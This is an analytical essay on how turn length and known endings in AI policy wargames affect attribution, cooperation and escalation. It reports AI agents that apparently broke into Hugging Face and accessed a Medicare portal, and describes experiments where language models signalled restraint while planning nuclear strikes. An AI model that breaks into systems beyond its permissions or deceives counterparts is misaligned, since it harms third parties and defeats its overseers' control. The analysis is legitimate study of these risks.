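These results should be treated with caution because the players were petty officers running imaginary countries, without a minister's experience or a real government behind them. Hermann tried to create working groups inside each government, but only one of the two planned pairs formed, and communication became concentrated on the central decision-maker. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small groups of leaders than about the organisations that normally notice a problem and pass it upwards.

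Hermann's definition is still useful for understanding turns because his "short time" refers to game time, the time before the situation changes, rather than the facilitator's deadline. A team might have 30 minutes of playing time to respond to a threat that will develop over three months of game time. Hermann would have called this an "innovative" situation, a surprise that poses a high threat but leaves plenty of time to respond. He expected governments in that position to investigate thoroughly and be open to new ideas.

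Hermann's example began in February 1947, when Britain told the United States it would stop giving Greece financial help. The American response developed over 15 weeks and led to the Marshall Plan. In a game with three-month turns, a team might get half an hour for almost all of that work. Hermann stressed that decision-makers act on the situation as they perceive it, so the players might treat it as an emergency even though the scenario gives them months.

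Turns can also slow a government that was ready to act quickly. From January 1948, the Soviet Union restricted transport to Berlin, and by early April General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift in case the Soviets closed the ground routes. When they began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for an airlift to begin the next day. In a game whose turns follow calendar quarters, the facilitator would announce the blockade on 30 June and the airlift would start on 30 September, 98 days after the blockade began. An officer with authority to act between turns could avoid most of that delay.

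Hermann called Berlin a "reflexive" situation, in which leaders expect the threat and have probably made a plan for it. Players in an AI crisis exercise also expect something to go wrong, because that's why the organisers invited them, but they haven't had the months that a government expecting trouble could have used to prepare. The Robot Insurgency participants had no detailed response plan written before the crisis, and they asked for one.

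### What one week decides in Robot Insurgency

Participants in Robot Insurgency couldn't prepare for both a Chinese attack and a rogue AI in the first turn, because the best responses were incompatible. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China, for example to stop it from moving in the Taiwan Strait, while also seeking deep cooperation with it. Terrorists were a third possibility, and participants might want China in a broad international coalition against them.

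In all four runs, participants also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and they said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action. A president who received this advice would have to decide whether to act on a guess or wait for better evidence while the next attack might already be under way.

Once the second turn reveals the attacker, a group that recommended mobilising against China can recommend working with China instead. In a real crisis, China might have spent the week between the turns mobilising in response, and its leaders might be unwilling to help. The players receive the missing evidence without having to live through the period when they would have needed it most.

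The length of the gap matters. If the evidence had arrived after a day, there would have been little time for a military response against the wrong country. The president would probably have had to choose without the evidence if it had taken three months. All four runs used a gap of about a week, so they can't show how much the participants' advice depended on its length.

Their conclusion that the government needs to attribute attacks quickly is more reliable, because it rests on their first-turn disagreements about how to respond, which came before the gap could affect them. Participants also identified measures that would make sense whoever had attacked, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could start on these during the missing week, but how much it could finish would depend on the length of the gap.

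### Two incidents from 2026

A real incident provides one check on the week that RAND's designers chose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

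Seven days passed between the end of the attack and that finding, so a gap of about a week was realistic in this case. Smith and colleagues had published their account of Robot Insurgency in October 2025, almost nine months before the attack. But this is only one incident, and OpenAI was tracing its own agents. Tracing agents that no company recognised as its own could take much longer.

*Red Kraken*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shows how close in time exercises and real events have become. CSIS ran a tabletop exercise on AI-enabled cyber threats with members of two House committees on 21 July, the day after OpenAI's finding.

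The other incident involved access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Reportedly, the access happened on 18 June, OpenAI knew about it in August and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

The table below shows both incidents replayed in games with different turn lengths. Weeks run from Monday to Sunday, and the longer turns follow calendar months and quarters. The facilitator announces each piece of news at the end of the turn in which people actually learned it, and responses take effect one turn later.

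| | Real date | One-week turns | One-month turns | Three-month turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public learns of the Hugging Face attack | 16 July | 19 July | 31 July | 30 September |
| OpenAI learns its agents were probably responsible | 20 July | 26 July | 31 July | 30 September |
| Response to that finding takes effect | From 20 July | 2 August | 31 August | 31 December |
| OpenAI knows about the Medicare access | August | Within a week | 31 August | 30 September |
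| Australian government learns of it | 10 September | 13 September | 30 September | 30 September |
| Government's response takes effect | From 10 September | 20 September | 31 October | 31 December |

Longer turns delay the response to the Hugging Face attack, but they also make the decision easier. With one-week turns, the players know about the attack from 19 July but don't learn who was responsible until 26 July, so they have to play a whole turn without knowing. With one-month or three-month turns, they learn both at once and never have to choose a response while uncertain about who was responsible.

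Whether players experience the doubt between two events depends partly on where the turns begin. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's finding were four days apart. If turn boundaries fell at random, the chance of one falling between the two events would be four days divided by the length of the turn, or about 57% for one-week turns, 13% for a 31-day month and 4% for a 92-day quarter. A game with long turns will therefore usually remove a short period of doubt, even if its designers don't intend it to.

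The Medicare case shows what can happen when a facilitator announces events by the date they happened instead of the date people discovered them. In a game with one-month turns, the government would hear about the access on 30 June, and its response would take effect on 31 July, 41 days before the real government knew about the access.

With three-month turns, the government would also hear on 30 June, 72 days early. But if the access had happened two weeks later, on 2 July, the facilitator wouldn't announce it until 30 September. The government would then hear 20 days late, although its ability to detect the access would be the same.

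A facilitator who keeps the real discovery dates avoids this problem, but three-month turns still remove one of the most important decisions in the incident. With one-month turns, a player in OpenAI's position learns of the access at the end of August and has the September turn to decide whether and how to tell the Australian government. With three-month turns, the company and the government both learn of it on 30 September, so the company never has to make that choice.

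## Do turns make cooperation harder or easier?

When players move simultaneously, one who breaks an agreement keeps the gain until the others can respond. Longer turns therefore make cheating more tempting, at least for players who think ahead and fear retaliation. Experiments with people support this. Some computer simulations show the opposite, mainly because their players copy successful neighbours instead of thinking ahead.

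### What a breach is worth

Suppose two AI labs agree to slow down for 24 months. While both keep the agreement, each gets 3 points a month. A lab that speeds up alone gets 5 points a month and the other gets nothing. Once the other lab can respond, it speeds up too, and both get 1 point a month until the end.

If R months remain and each turn lasts T months, keeping the agreement is worth 3R points. Breaking it is worth 5T for the turn in which the cheating goes unanswered, plus R − T for the months of retaliation. Cheating scores higher when 5T + R − T is more than 3R, which simplifies to R < 2T, meaning that less than two turns remain.

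| Months left | Keep the agreement | Break it, six-month turns | Break it, one-month turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 72 | 48 | 28 |
| 18 | 54 | 42 | 22 |
| 12 | 36 | 36 | 16 |
| 6 | 18 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | No decision | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | No decision | 5 |

With six-month turns, the labs decide when 24, 18, 12 and 6 months remain. A lab gains from cheating only at the last decision, so the agreement is at risk for the final six months. With one-month turns, it's at risk only for the final month. The labs have the same goals in both games, but observers of the first game would have more reason to conclude that AI agreements don't last.

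This calculation assumes that each lab trusts the other to cooperate until someone cheats. If a lab expects the other to cheat on the last turn, it has a reason to cheat one turn earlier. That would end cooperation six months sooner in the game with six-month turns and one month sooner in the game with one-month turns.

It also assumes that retaliation is still possible. If six months of unanswered work would let a lab build a system that its rival could never catch up with, the lab could benefit from cheating at any time, even with years left. One month might not be enough to build such a system.

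### Turn length stands in for the reaction lag

Turn length matters in this example only because the other lab has to wait a turn to respond. A lab gains by cheating when the time left is less than twice the other lab's reaction lag, which includes the time it takes to discover the breach.

For example, the labs might play one-month turns, while inspectors need five months to discover a secret training run and the other lab needs another month to respond. The lag is then six months, and a lab gains by cheating whenever fewer than 12 months remain. That puts the last 11 months at risk, compared with the last six months in the game with six-month turns. The lag is the same in both games, but a lab with monthly turns has more opportunities to start cheating.

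Long turns can also make cooperation easier. The labs might play six-month turns under an agreement with an automatic penalty, which the facilitator applies one month after any breach. A lab that cheats with six months left gets 5 points in the first month and 5 over the remaining five, for a total of 10, compared with 18 for keeping the agreement. A lab gains nothing by cheating at any of the four decision points, even though the turns are long.

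In Intelligence Rising, the lag can be longer than the two-year turn because teams can keep their policy actions and research allocations secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* gives the example of a company that signs a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research is complete, then keeps advancing it in secret. With the payoffs above, a breach that the others discover at once would benefit the cheater only in the last two years. If the breach stayed secret for one extra turn, the lag would be four years, and cheating would benefit the cheater in the last six years of a game that usually covers ten to fourteen years.

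Facilitators of Intelligence Rising can also run a defection check. After the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator privately asks each one whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with significant research resources tries anyway.

Those teams could have been responding to the two-year wait for retaliation, to weak verification or to the size of the prize. The facilitators report that players rarely prioritized audits of AI labs, which would have shortened the time to discovery. The teams' broken treaties therefore don't show how well a treaty with serious inspections would hold.

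### Prisoner's dilemmas that last a minute

In the early 1990s, a computerised system let US airlines change their fares quickly and watch each other's. According to the US Department of Justice, this helped them cooperate to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) uses this case to introduce a laboratory test of whether fast responses encourage cooperation.

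Their participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then switched to new anonymous partners. A full minute of mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, while someone who cooperated for the whole minute with a partner who never did got nothing. The experimenters varied the other two payoffs. A player earned 14 or 18 points a minute while defecting alone, and each player earned 4 or 8 a minute while both defected.

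In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time and saw their partner's choice immediately. Another version divided the minute into eight 7.5-second steps. Only the last choice in each step counted, and players learned their partner's choice when the step ended. In the one-shot version, a single choice determined the payoff for the whole minute.

The table gives the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation, after players had completed 12 practice rounds.

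| Points for defecting alone / both defecting | Continuous | Eight steps | One shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All payoffs | 89.3% | 25.0% | 0% |

The calculation for the two labs helps explain why the payoffs mattered so much in the eight-step version. With 14 and 4 points, a player gains by cheating when less than about 1.7 times the lag remains. With 18 and 8, a player gains when less than five times the lag remains, because the temptation is greater and the cheater loses less from retaliation. Five lags are 37.5 seconds with eight steps, but only about three seconds in the continuous version, where players typically took 0.6 seconds to answer a defection.

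Most pairs in the continuous version began cooperating within about three seconds and continued until shortly before the end. When someone defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair eventually went back to cooperating 85% of the time.

Friedman and Oprea then ran sessions that split the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 steps, using payoffs of 18 and 4. Cooperation never got started with two or four steps. With more steps, it rose almost in a straight line as the lag fell, and with 60 steps it was close to its level in continuous time.

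In their explanation, a player faces a partner who will defect at some unknown time. A player who waits for the partner to defect first risks, at most, the losses from being exploited for one lag and the missed gain from defecting first. Defecting much too early means giving up cooperation for all the remaining time. When the lag is short, the player loses almost nothing by waiting.

If players don't mind losing a few points in this way, the predicted share of cooperation is 1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y). Here x is the payoff for defecting alone, y is the payoff when both defect, and τ (tau) is the lag as a fraction of the whole game. With x = 18, y = 4 and eight steps, the formula gives 47%, close to the 50% in the experiment. Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that the formula depends on simplifying assumptions they can't fully justify and that other equilibria are possible.

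When the two labs' payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 10, the formula predicts about 85% cooperation with one-month turns and little or none with six-month turns. The difference was much smaller in the first calculation, where each lab trusted the other until the end. When players have to guess when their partner will cheat, long turns could do far more harm to cooperation than exposing the last few months to cheating.

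A two-year exercise with three-month turns has eight turns, so the lag between a breach and the response is the same fraction of the game as in the eight-step experiment. In the continuous version, the lag was about 1% of the game. To match that in a two-year exercise, a government would have to discover a breach and respond within about a week.

Running the game clock continuously could shorten the lag between a breach and the response, but players would still need time to talk. If 30 minutes of play represents three months, a team that notices a breach and responds within a minute has a lag of about three days. If the team needs ten minutes to agree on a response, the lag is a month. Treaty negotiations would also use up a month of game time every ten minutes, whereas a turn-based game stops the clock for them. Turns can therefore make agreements easier to reach, but harder to keep because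 responses to breaches take longer in game time.

The experiment doesn't show how large either effect would be in a policy exercise. Its players couldn't talk, and communication might help people cooperate even when responses are slow. The players also had a dozen rounds of practice, while many officials will play an AI exercise only once.

### Fixed and random endings

People who play a prisoner's dilemma in separate steps often cooperate less when they know which step is the last. *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) tested whether this also happens when players can respond almost immediately. The participants, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch their choice about six times a second. Each played 23 games, always against a new partner.

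Some participants knew that every game would last exactly 60 seconds, and others knew that every game would last exactly 20. For the rest, the computer drew at random every 0.16 seconds to decide whether the game would end, with the odds set so that games lasted 60 or 20 seconds on average.

| Length | Fixed ending: mean / median cooperation | Random ending: mean / median cooperation |
|---|---|---|
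| 60 seconds | 65.5% / 84.0% | 66.9% / 84.8% |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% / 79.2% | 52.3% / 47.0% |

The type of ending made almost no difference in the longer games. In the shorter ones, people cooperated more when they knew exactly when the game would end, the reverse of what Dal Bó (2005) found in games played in steps.

Bigoni and colleagues think that participants in the short random games had more trouble learning that cooperation pays. Some of these games ended within a few seconds, before a defector's partner had time to respond, so defecting from the start sometimes turned out well. The experimenters then ran more games with the same varied lengths but told players each length in advance. Mean cooperation was 57.1%, between the rates for the short random games and the short fixed ones. Both varying the length and not telling players what it was seem to have reduced cooperation, with the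 second having the larger effect.

People usually learn to defect earlier as they gain experience in games played in steps, but in the 60-second games with a fixed ending, they learned to defect later. Pairs who stopped cooperating for good did so on average 17.7 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7.1 seconds before the end in their last five. People who play an AI exercise once are more like the beginners, who stopped cooperating with almost a third of the game left.

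These results make it risky to apply advice about endings from turn-based games to running-time games, or the reverse. Hiding the end date might help players cooperate in a game with long turns but do nothing for cooperation, or even harm it, in running-time play. Bigoni and colleagues also warn that their findings depend on players seeing each other's actions perfectly. If players can't, the benefit of quick responses may shrink or disappear. For example, a government that can respond to a secret training run within a day still has to find it first.

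### Simulations in which turns protect cooperation

In a computer simulation, Nowak and May (1992) put many cooperators and defectors on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Players had no memory. After each round, every position simultaneously took on the strategy of the highest scorer in its neighbourhood. Cooperators and defectors survived together indefinitely, in patterns that kept changing.

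Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, suspected that simultaneous updates were responsible for the pattern Nowak and May had found. They repeated the simulation on a grid of 99 by 99 players, starting with one defector in the middle and cooperators everywhere else. When everyone updated together, they got the same kind of pattern. They then let at most one player update at a time, at the same average rate, and within about a hundred generations every player was defecting.

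The two versions diverge from the first step. With simultaneous updates, all eight neighbours of the first defector copy it at once, so it has nobody left to exploit. If they update one at a time, the original defector still has seven cooperators to exploit after the first neighbour switches. It still does very well, so the other neighbours copy it too.

Huberman and Glance argued that social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at the same time. People act at different times, often on old or wrong information. A simulation that forces them to act simultaneously could create cooperation that wouldn't otherwise exist.

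Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperation could also survive in continuous time. The original result therefore did not depend entirely on the timing of moves, although Huberman and Glance had shown that timing could determine the outcome in at least some cases.

The effect can also reverse in the Snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would shovel alone rather than stay stuck. EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations* describes a version in which each player cooperates with some probability. In this version, arranging players on a grid makes cooperation more common if they update their strategies at different times, but less common if they update together.

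Delays can reduce or increase cooperation. In the Santa Cruz experiment, a longer delay reduced it. When Huberman and Glance had their players update one at a time using old scores, longer delays led to more cooperation.

The two results are compatible because delay has a different effect in each setting. A student who expects quick retaliation has a reason not to cheat, and a longer lag weakens that reason. Players on the grid copy whoever has done well, without anticipating others' moves or retaliating against a particular neighbour, so a delay changes which past successes they copy. Cooperation survives on the grid when cooperators are grouped together and benefit from each other, and the timing of updates affects how quickly defectors break up those groups.

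The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the players in a model make decisions, which game they play and whom they meet. AI policy exercises are usually closer to the laboratory experiments than to the grid. In them, a small number of teams negotiate, remember broken promises and try to anticipate retaliation, so long simultaneous turns will probably make agreements harder to keep. A simulation in which hundreds of companies copy their most profitable competitor could behave more like the grid. Its designers would need to test both kinds of updating before claiming that turns help or hurt cooperation.

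Simultaneous updates can also be realistic. *Effects of Space in 2× 2 Games* uses them for populations whose generations don't overlap, such as insects that all die before their young mature, and uses one-at-a-time updates for overlapping generations. By the same reasoning, simultaneous turns could suit countries that all submit their commitments on a treaty's fixed date, but they are a poor match for labs that can start a training run on any day.

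### Games that start late

A game's starting date also affects how much cooperation is possible. One run of the AI Futures exercise began about nine months before superintelligence. The players representing the Chinese government were competent and wanted to prevent both an AI takeover and US dominance, but they couldn't get the United States and its leading lab to stop, and the AIs won easily. A participant thought the late start had left China little time to act.

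China had other problems besides time. The United States had more computing power and international influence, and China had little to offer a leading country that didn't worry about losing control of its AI. In another run, the US government was the one worried about a takeover. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. The start date alone can't explain the difference between these games.

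Cooperation is harder when less time is left. Suppose superintelligence ends the period in which anyone can retaliate, and the two countries have the same payoffs as the labs. If they sign an agreement with nine months left, a country does better by cheating from the first day when the other takes more than four and a half months to react. With 24 months left, the other would have to take more than a year.

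The time needed to negotiate makes this worse. A nine-month game with three-month turns gives the countries three rounds. If they use two to agree on terms, only three months remain when the agreement starts, and cheating is advantageous from the start unless someone can respond within six weeks. In a 24-month game, the same negotiations would leave 18 months, and the agreement would be worth keeping for the first 15 if responding to cheating took three months.

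Intelligence Rising gives players much more game time. Its facilitators report that the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually signing agreements with rigorous verification. A game that starts nine months before superintelligence leaves too little time for most of this, whatever the players decide. It begins at about the stage when Intelligence Rising players hurry to negotiate and often fail.

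A year in the game gives players less opportunity to build trust than a real year would, however. Four years pass in about an hour of play, while real diplomats would meet hundreds of times in that period and see whether the other side kept many small promises. On the other hand, 38 of the 43 games involved groups that existed before the game, such as students on the same course or staff of the same company. Players who already know each other may trust each other more easily than rival governments would.

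Starting earlier makes a game longer, which gives players more time to build trust but also more opportunities to lose it, because their agreements have to survive changes of government. The facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements, though how much depended on how players portrayed the new president. A nine-month game might contain no election, while a ten-year game of Intelligence Rising has at least two.

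Starting a game late may still be realistic, because governments might do little about advanced AI until it's nearly here. Officials would then need practice at negotiating in a hurry. But designers choose what happened before the game as well as when it starts. In the standard AI Futures exercise, for example, China's theft of a US model gives the two governments a reason to distrust each other from the start.

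A different nine-month game could open with inspectors already working in both countries' data centres, under an agreement that both had kept for four years. If the inspectors could detect a breach and trigger a response within a month, neither country would gain by cheating at any decision point, given three-month turns and the payoffs above. Players would have just as little time before superintelligence, but they would already have the institutions that make an agreement worth keeping.

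## Do deadlines and a known last turn cause escalation?

A known last turn gives players a reason to gamble, because nobody will play through the consequences. Players may also face a deadline within the scenario, such as a rival who is about to deploy a dangerous AI system. That kind of deadline could push real governments into desperate moves too. Most exercises combine the two pressures, so it is hard to tell which one caused a violent ending. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared simulated nuclear crises with and without deadlines, using language models as the players. One of the three models was far more aggressive in the games with deadlines, but those games also used different scenarios.

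### What players stop paying for

Suppose a government is losing an AI race and considers sabotaging the leader's data centres. Sabotage would raise its chance of winning from 10% to 30%, an expected gain of 20 points if winning is worth 100. But it would also start a conflict in which the government would lose 25 points every later turn. If any turns remain, sabotage loses the government at least 5 points on balance. On the last turn, it gains 20 because the game ends before the conflict does any damage.

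The last-turn effect occurs when players know the game is about to end, so they can start a war without facing its consequences in later turns. The war would still be just as destructive in the imagined world. Players also no longer need a good reputation or the forces they might lose in a fight, so they can risk both.

The strength of the effect depends on what the players care about. An official who takes the role seriously might refuse to start a war on any turn, while a player who mainly wants to win, or who has been careful for three hours and is curious what would happen, might start one on the last turn.

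A deadline differs from a last turn because events continue after a deadline. If mining permits expire on Friday, a government that starts a war on Thursday to get them still has to fight on Saturday. If the organisers stop the game on Friday, they turn the deadline into a last turn, and the player avoids most of the war's consequences.

### How far back the effect reaches

In theory, a known last turn can affect every turn before it. Suppose the two labs from the earlier slowdown agreement now play four turns. As before, each lab earns 3 points a turn if both keep the agreement, 5 if it alone cheats, 0 if only the other lab cheats, and 1 if both cheat.

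Nobody can retaliate after turn four, so both labs cheat then. Expecting that, they cheat on turn three as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, leads them to cheat on turns two and one. Each lab ends up with 4 points instead of the 12 it could have had.

The argument holds only if each lab is certain that the other will follow it to the end. If one lab thinks the other might cooperate until somebody cheats, it can earn more by waiting to cheat. People in experiments often wait. In the Santa Cruz experiment, pairs who knew their game had eight steps still cooperated half the time under some payoffs.

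It also depends on the last turn having only one stable outcome. In a nuclear crisis, a government may do best to stand firm if its opponent will back down, but to back down if its opponent won't. The last turn then has two stable outcomes, and each side prefers a different one. Players can reward an opponent's earlier restraint by letting it have the outcome it prefers, so knowing when the game ends doesn't by itself make restraint pointless.

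If players followed the argument all the way, they would turn on each other at the start, and the last turn would be no different from the others. A game in which people cooperate for three hours and betray each other in the last ten minutes suggests that they think only a turn or two ahead.

If the game ends at random, the labs don't know which turn is the last, so they can't reason backward from it. Suppose each turn is followed by another with probability δ, and a lab that cheats once faces cheating from then on. Keeping the agreement yields 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while breaking it yields 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping it is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so the labs have a reason to cooperate if the game has at most a 50% chance of ending after each turn.

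Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas between language models and varied the chance that a game would end after each round. According to Payne's summary of nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those who defected. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which was disastrous against hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. The models' written explanations covered how long the game might last and what the opponent was like. The models seem to have taken the game's likely length into account, but they behaved very differently from one another in the same game, so the chance of ending can't by itself predict how much a model will cooperate.

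### How games of Intelligence Rising end

In Intelligence Rising, the United States and China often reach the last rounds without a settlement and then rush to negotiate one. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, these talks usually fail. When the teams draft an agreement, somebody often breaks it, and cyberattacks or military conflict follow in the closing minutes. More than one team often completes the game's most advanced AI on the final turn, and each rolls separately to see whether its system is safe. If any of them is unsafe, the story ends badly. In quite a few games the runner-up attacks to stop the leader from finishing that AI, and in a few somebody uses nuclear weapons.

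These are the facilitators' recollections, and they don't include a count of each kind of ending. A group that has booked four hours can also usually guess which round is last, even if nobody announces it.

Hiding when the game ends would probably reduce defections in the closing minutes, because a team that broke a treaty might then face retaliation. It wouldn't prevent all of them, since a team that expects its new AI to make retaliation impossible has the same reason to cheat whether or not it knows when play stops.

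The negotiations may have failed because teams started them too late or because the rounds were too short. Real governments could also run out of time if they started talking when a rival was months from deployment. But the game fits two years of diplomacy into a half-hour round along with everything else, so talks can fail even when the imagined governments have plenty of time. An unknown ending might persuade teams to start negotiating earlier, but it wouldn't give them longer to talk in each round.

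It's harder to tell whether the clock causes teams to deploy on the final turn, because deployment can itself end the game. A team that safely builds the technology wins, which makes that turn the last one regardless of the schedule. To find out how much the schedule matters, the facilitators would have to compare games that ended because a team deployed with games that ran out of time.

Several teams can also finish together for reasons unrelated to the clock. They may all build on the same published breakthrough, or one bloc may steal another's research. The clock matters more if the theft happens while the facilitator is resolving the final turn, because the thief can then deploy the stolen work and the victim has no later turn to respond.

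Teams' refusal to wait for more safety research looks more like a last-turn effect. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew about the risks from their backgrounds. Players in some games had agreed to pause AI development at an earlier stage, and the facilitators found that this often led to better outcomes.

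For example, a team's system might have a 50% chance of being safe now and an 80% chance after one more turn of research. If the team cares only about winning, it should wait if the chance that it can still deploy first next turn is above 62.5%. On a known last turn that chance is zero, so the team deploys.

Now suppose the ending is unknown. There is a one-in-six chance that play stops after this turn and, if play continues, a one-in-ten chance that a rival deploys first. The team has a 75% chance of getting its next turn, and waiting gives it a 60% chance of success, so it should wait. But if the rival has a one-in-two chance of deploying first, waiting gives the team only a 33% chance of success, and it should deploy at once. In this example, an unknown ending removes the artificial reason to hurry, but the risk that the rival deploys first is still a real reason.

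Attacks by the runner-up are the most likely to still happen when players don't know which turn is the last. The facilitators think that a losing state will see its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already guarantees its independence. A team that attacks for this reason is worried about what follows the deployment, whereas the last-turn effect comes from ignoring what would happen after the game ends. Real governments could have the same fear. Still, a known ending can make the consequences of an attack seem less serious than they would be, and with two-year turns the runner-up might have only one chance to act before its rival finishes.

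### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The countries loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. One has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army.

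In each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own abilities, then predicts the opponent's next action. Finally, it chooses a public signal of its intended action and an actual action, which can differ from the signal. Each model commits to both before seeing the other's signal or action for that turn.

The program then compares the two actions and gives territory to whichever side escalated further, in proportion to the gap. Fighting wears down both sides' forces. An accident can push a nuclear-level action one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knows it was unintended. A territorial lead of five points wins the game outright.

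The models choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to nuclear war. They receive descriptions of the actions but not the scores Payne uses to compare them. Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration scores 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scores 450, a threat to destroy cities scores 850, and an all-out nuclear attack scores 1,000.

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, depending on the scenario. Payne told the models about the deadline and stopped the game when it arrived. The model holding more territory at that point won. The wins in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

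| | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Of the three models, only GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in the deadline games. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 to 900, and it reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 100% of games, up from 17%. Claude's average action hardly changed, and its median highest action was about 850 in both groups. It lost more often mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more aggressive. Gemini's average hardly changed either, although it deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, in a deadline game.

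GPT-5.2's explanations sometimes closely match the last-turn effect. In one game, two countries competed for mineral deposits, and the permits expired after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It also wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of the first 18 turns. On turn 18 it announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional attack. On turn 19 of 20 it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack. By then, GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint had almost no future value, but it could still help GPT-5.2 surprise an opponent.

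The rules encourage this kind of gamble. A nuclear exchange destroys much of both sides' forces, but surviving forces have no value once play stops. A threat also gains territory in the same turn, before the opponent knows about it. A player can therefore win on the last turn by making a threat, before the opponent can give in or refuse. In one 12-turn game, Claude led by almost four points at turn 11 when GPT-5.2 threatened its cities and won outright. Winning outright required a swing of about nine points in at most two turns.

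A known last turn sets off backward induction even when players move simultaneously, as the two labs do in the example. Payne chose simultaneous moves partly because he thought that taking turns one after the other would reduce a crisis to a simple exercise in backward induction, but his deadline games have a known last turn.

### What changed besides the deadline

Payne calls the comparison a natural experiment, meaning that circumstances separated the games into groups as an experimenter might have. He acknowledges in a footnote that he can't fully isolate the effect of time because the deadlines are tied to particular scenarios. But he argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, so the time limits are a better explanation than the details of any one scenario.

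GPT-5.2's change is unlikely to be due to luck. It reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in one of its six open-ended plays, counting both sides of its game against itself, and in all eight deadline games. If those nine cases had been spread at random among the 14, the chance of so few being open-ended would be about 0.3%. This calculation treats the 14 as independent, which isn't quite true, but the gap is large. The comparison can't show which difference between the groups caused the change.

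The open-ended games used stories about a test of an alliance and a rising power challenging a declining one. Their prompts include warnings that backing down will look weak, but they don't mention nuclear weapons. Three of the four deadline prompts mention them. In the First Strike prompt, the opponent may launch within hours and success requires "decisive nuclear action". In Regime Survival, defeat means the end of the nation's independence and "all options must be considered". In Standoff, one side's prompt describes it as weaker in conventional forces and forced to rely on nuclear deterrence.

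The contest over minerals is the most useful of the four scenarios because its prompt is the only one that mentions neither nuclear weapons nor a threat to the nation's survival. GPT-5.2's highest actions there ranged from 450 to 725, compared with 725 to 1,000 in the other three. The model still used nuclear weapons without being encouraged to by the prompt, but it stopped at a lower level than it usually did when the prompt mentioned them. Each scenario had only two games, so this is weak evidence at most.

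Even the minerals prompt adds more than a deadline, because it also states that whoever controls more territory after turn 15 wins the entire concession. The alliance and rising-power prompts describe success in terms of credibility and status but give no specific condition for winning. The clearer objective in the minerals prompt could have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive even without a deadline.

The timing of the escalation also only partly fits the last-turn effect. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks came on turns 4 and 5 of First Strike, at least ten turns before its deadline. The prompt implied that an attack could come at any moment, which is a reason to strike early that has little to do with the deadline. The third attack came on turn 19 of 20 in Regime Survival. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents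 that made an already extreme choice worse.

The models knew that even the open-ended games would end by turn 40. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns. Neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use, even though one was slightly behind and had nothing to lose by gambling at the end. In a different game, Claude jumped to a threat against cities on turn 40 after signalling something much milder, and described its position as catastrophic. A known last turn alone was apparently not enough to make GPT-5.2 gamble. It may have needed the deadline to be close, or the prompt to explain what missing it would mean.

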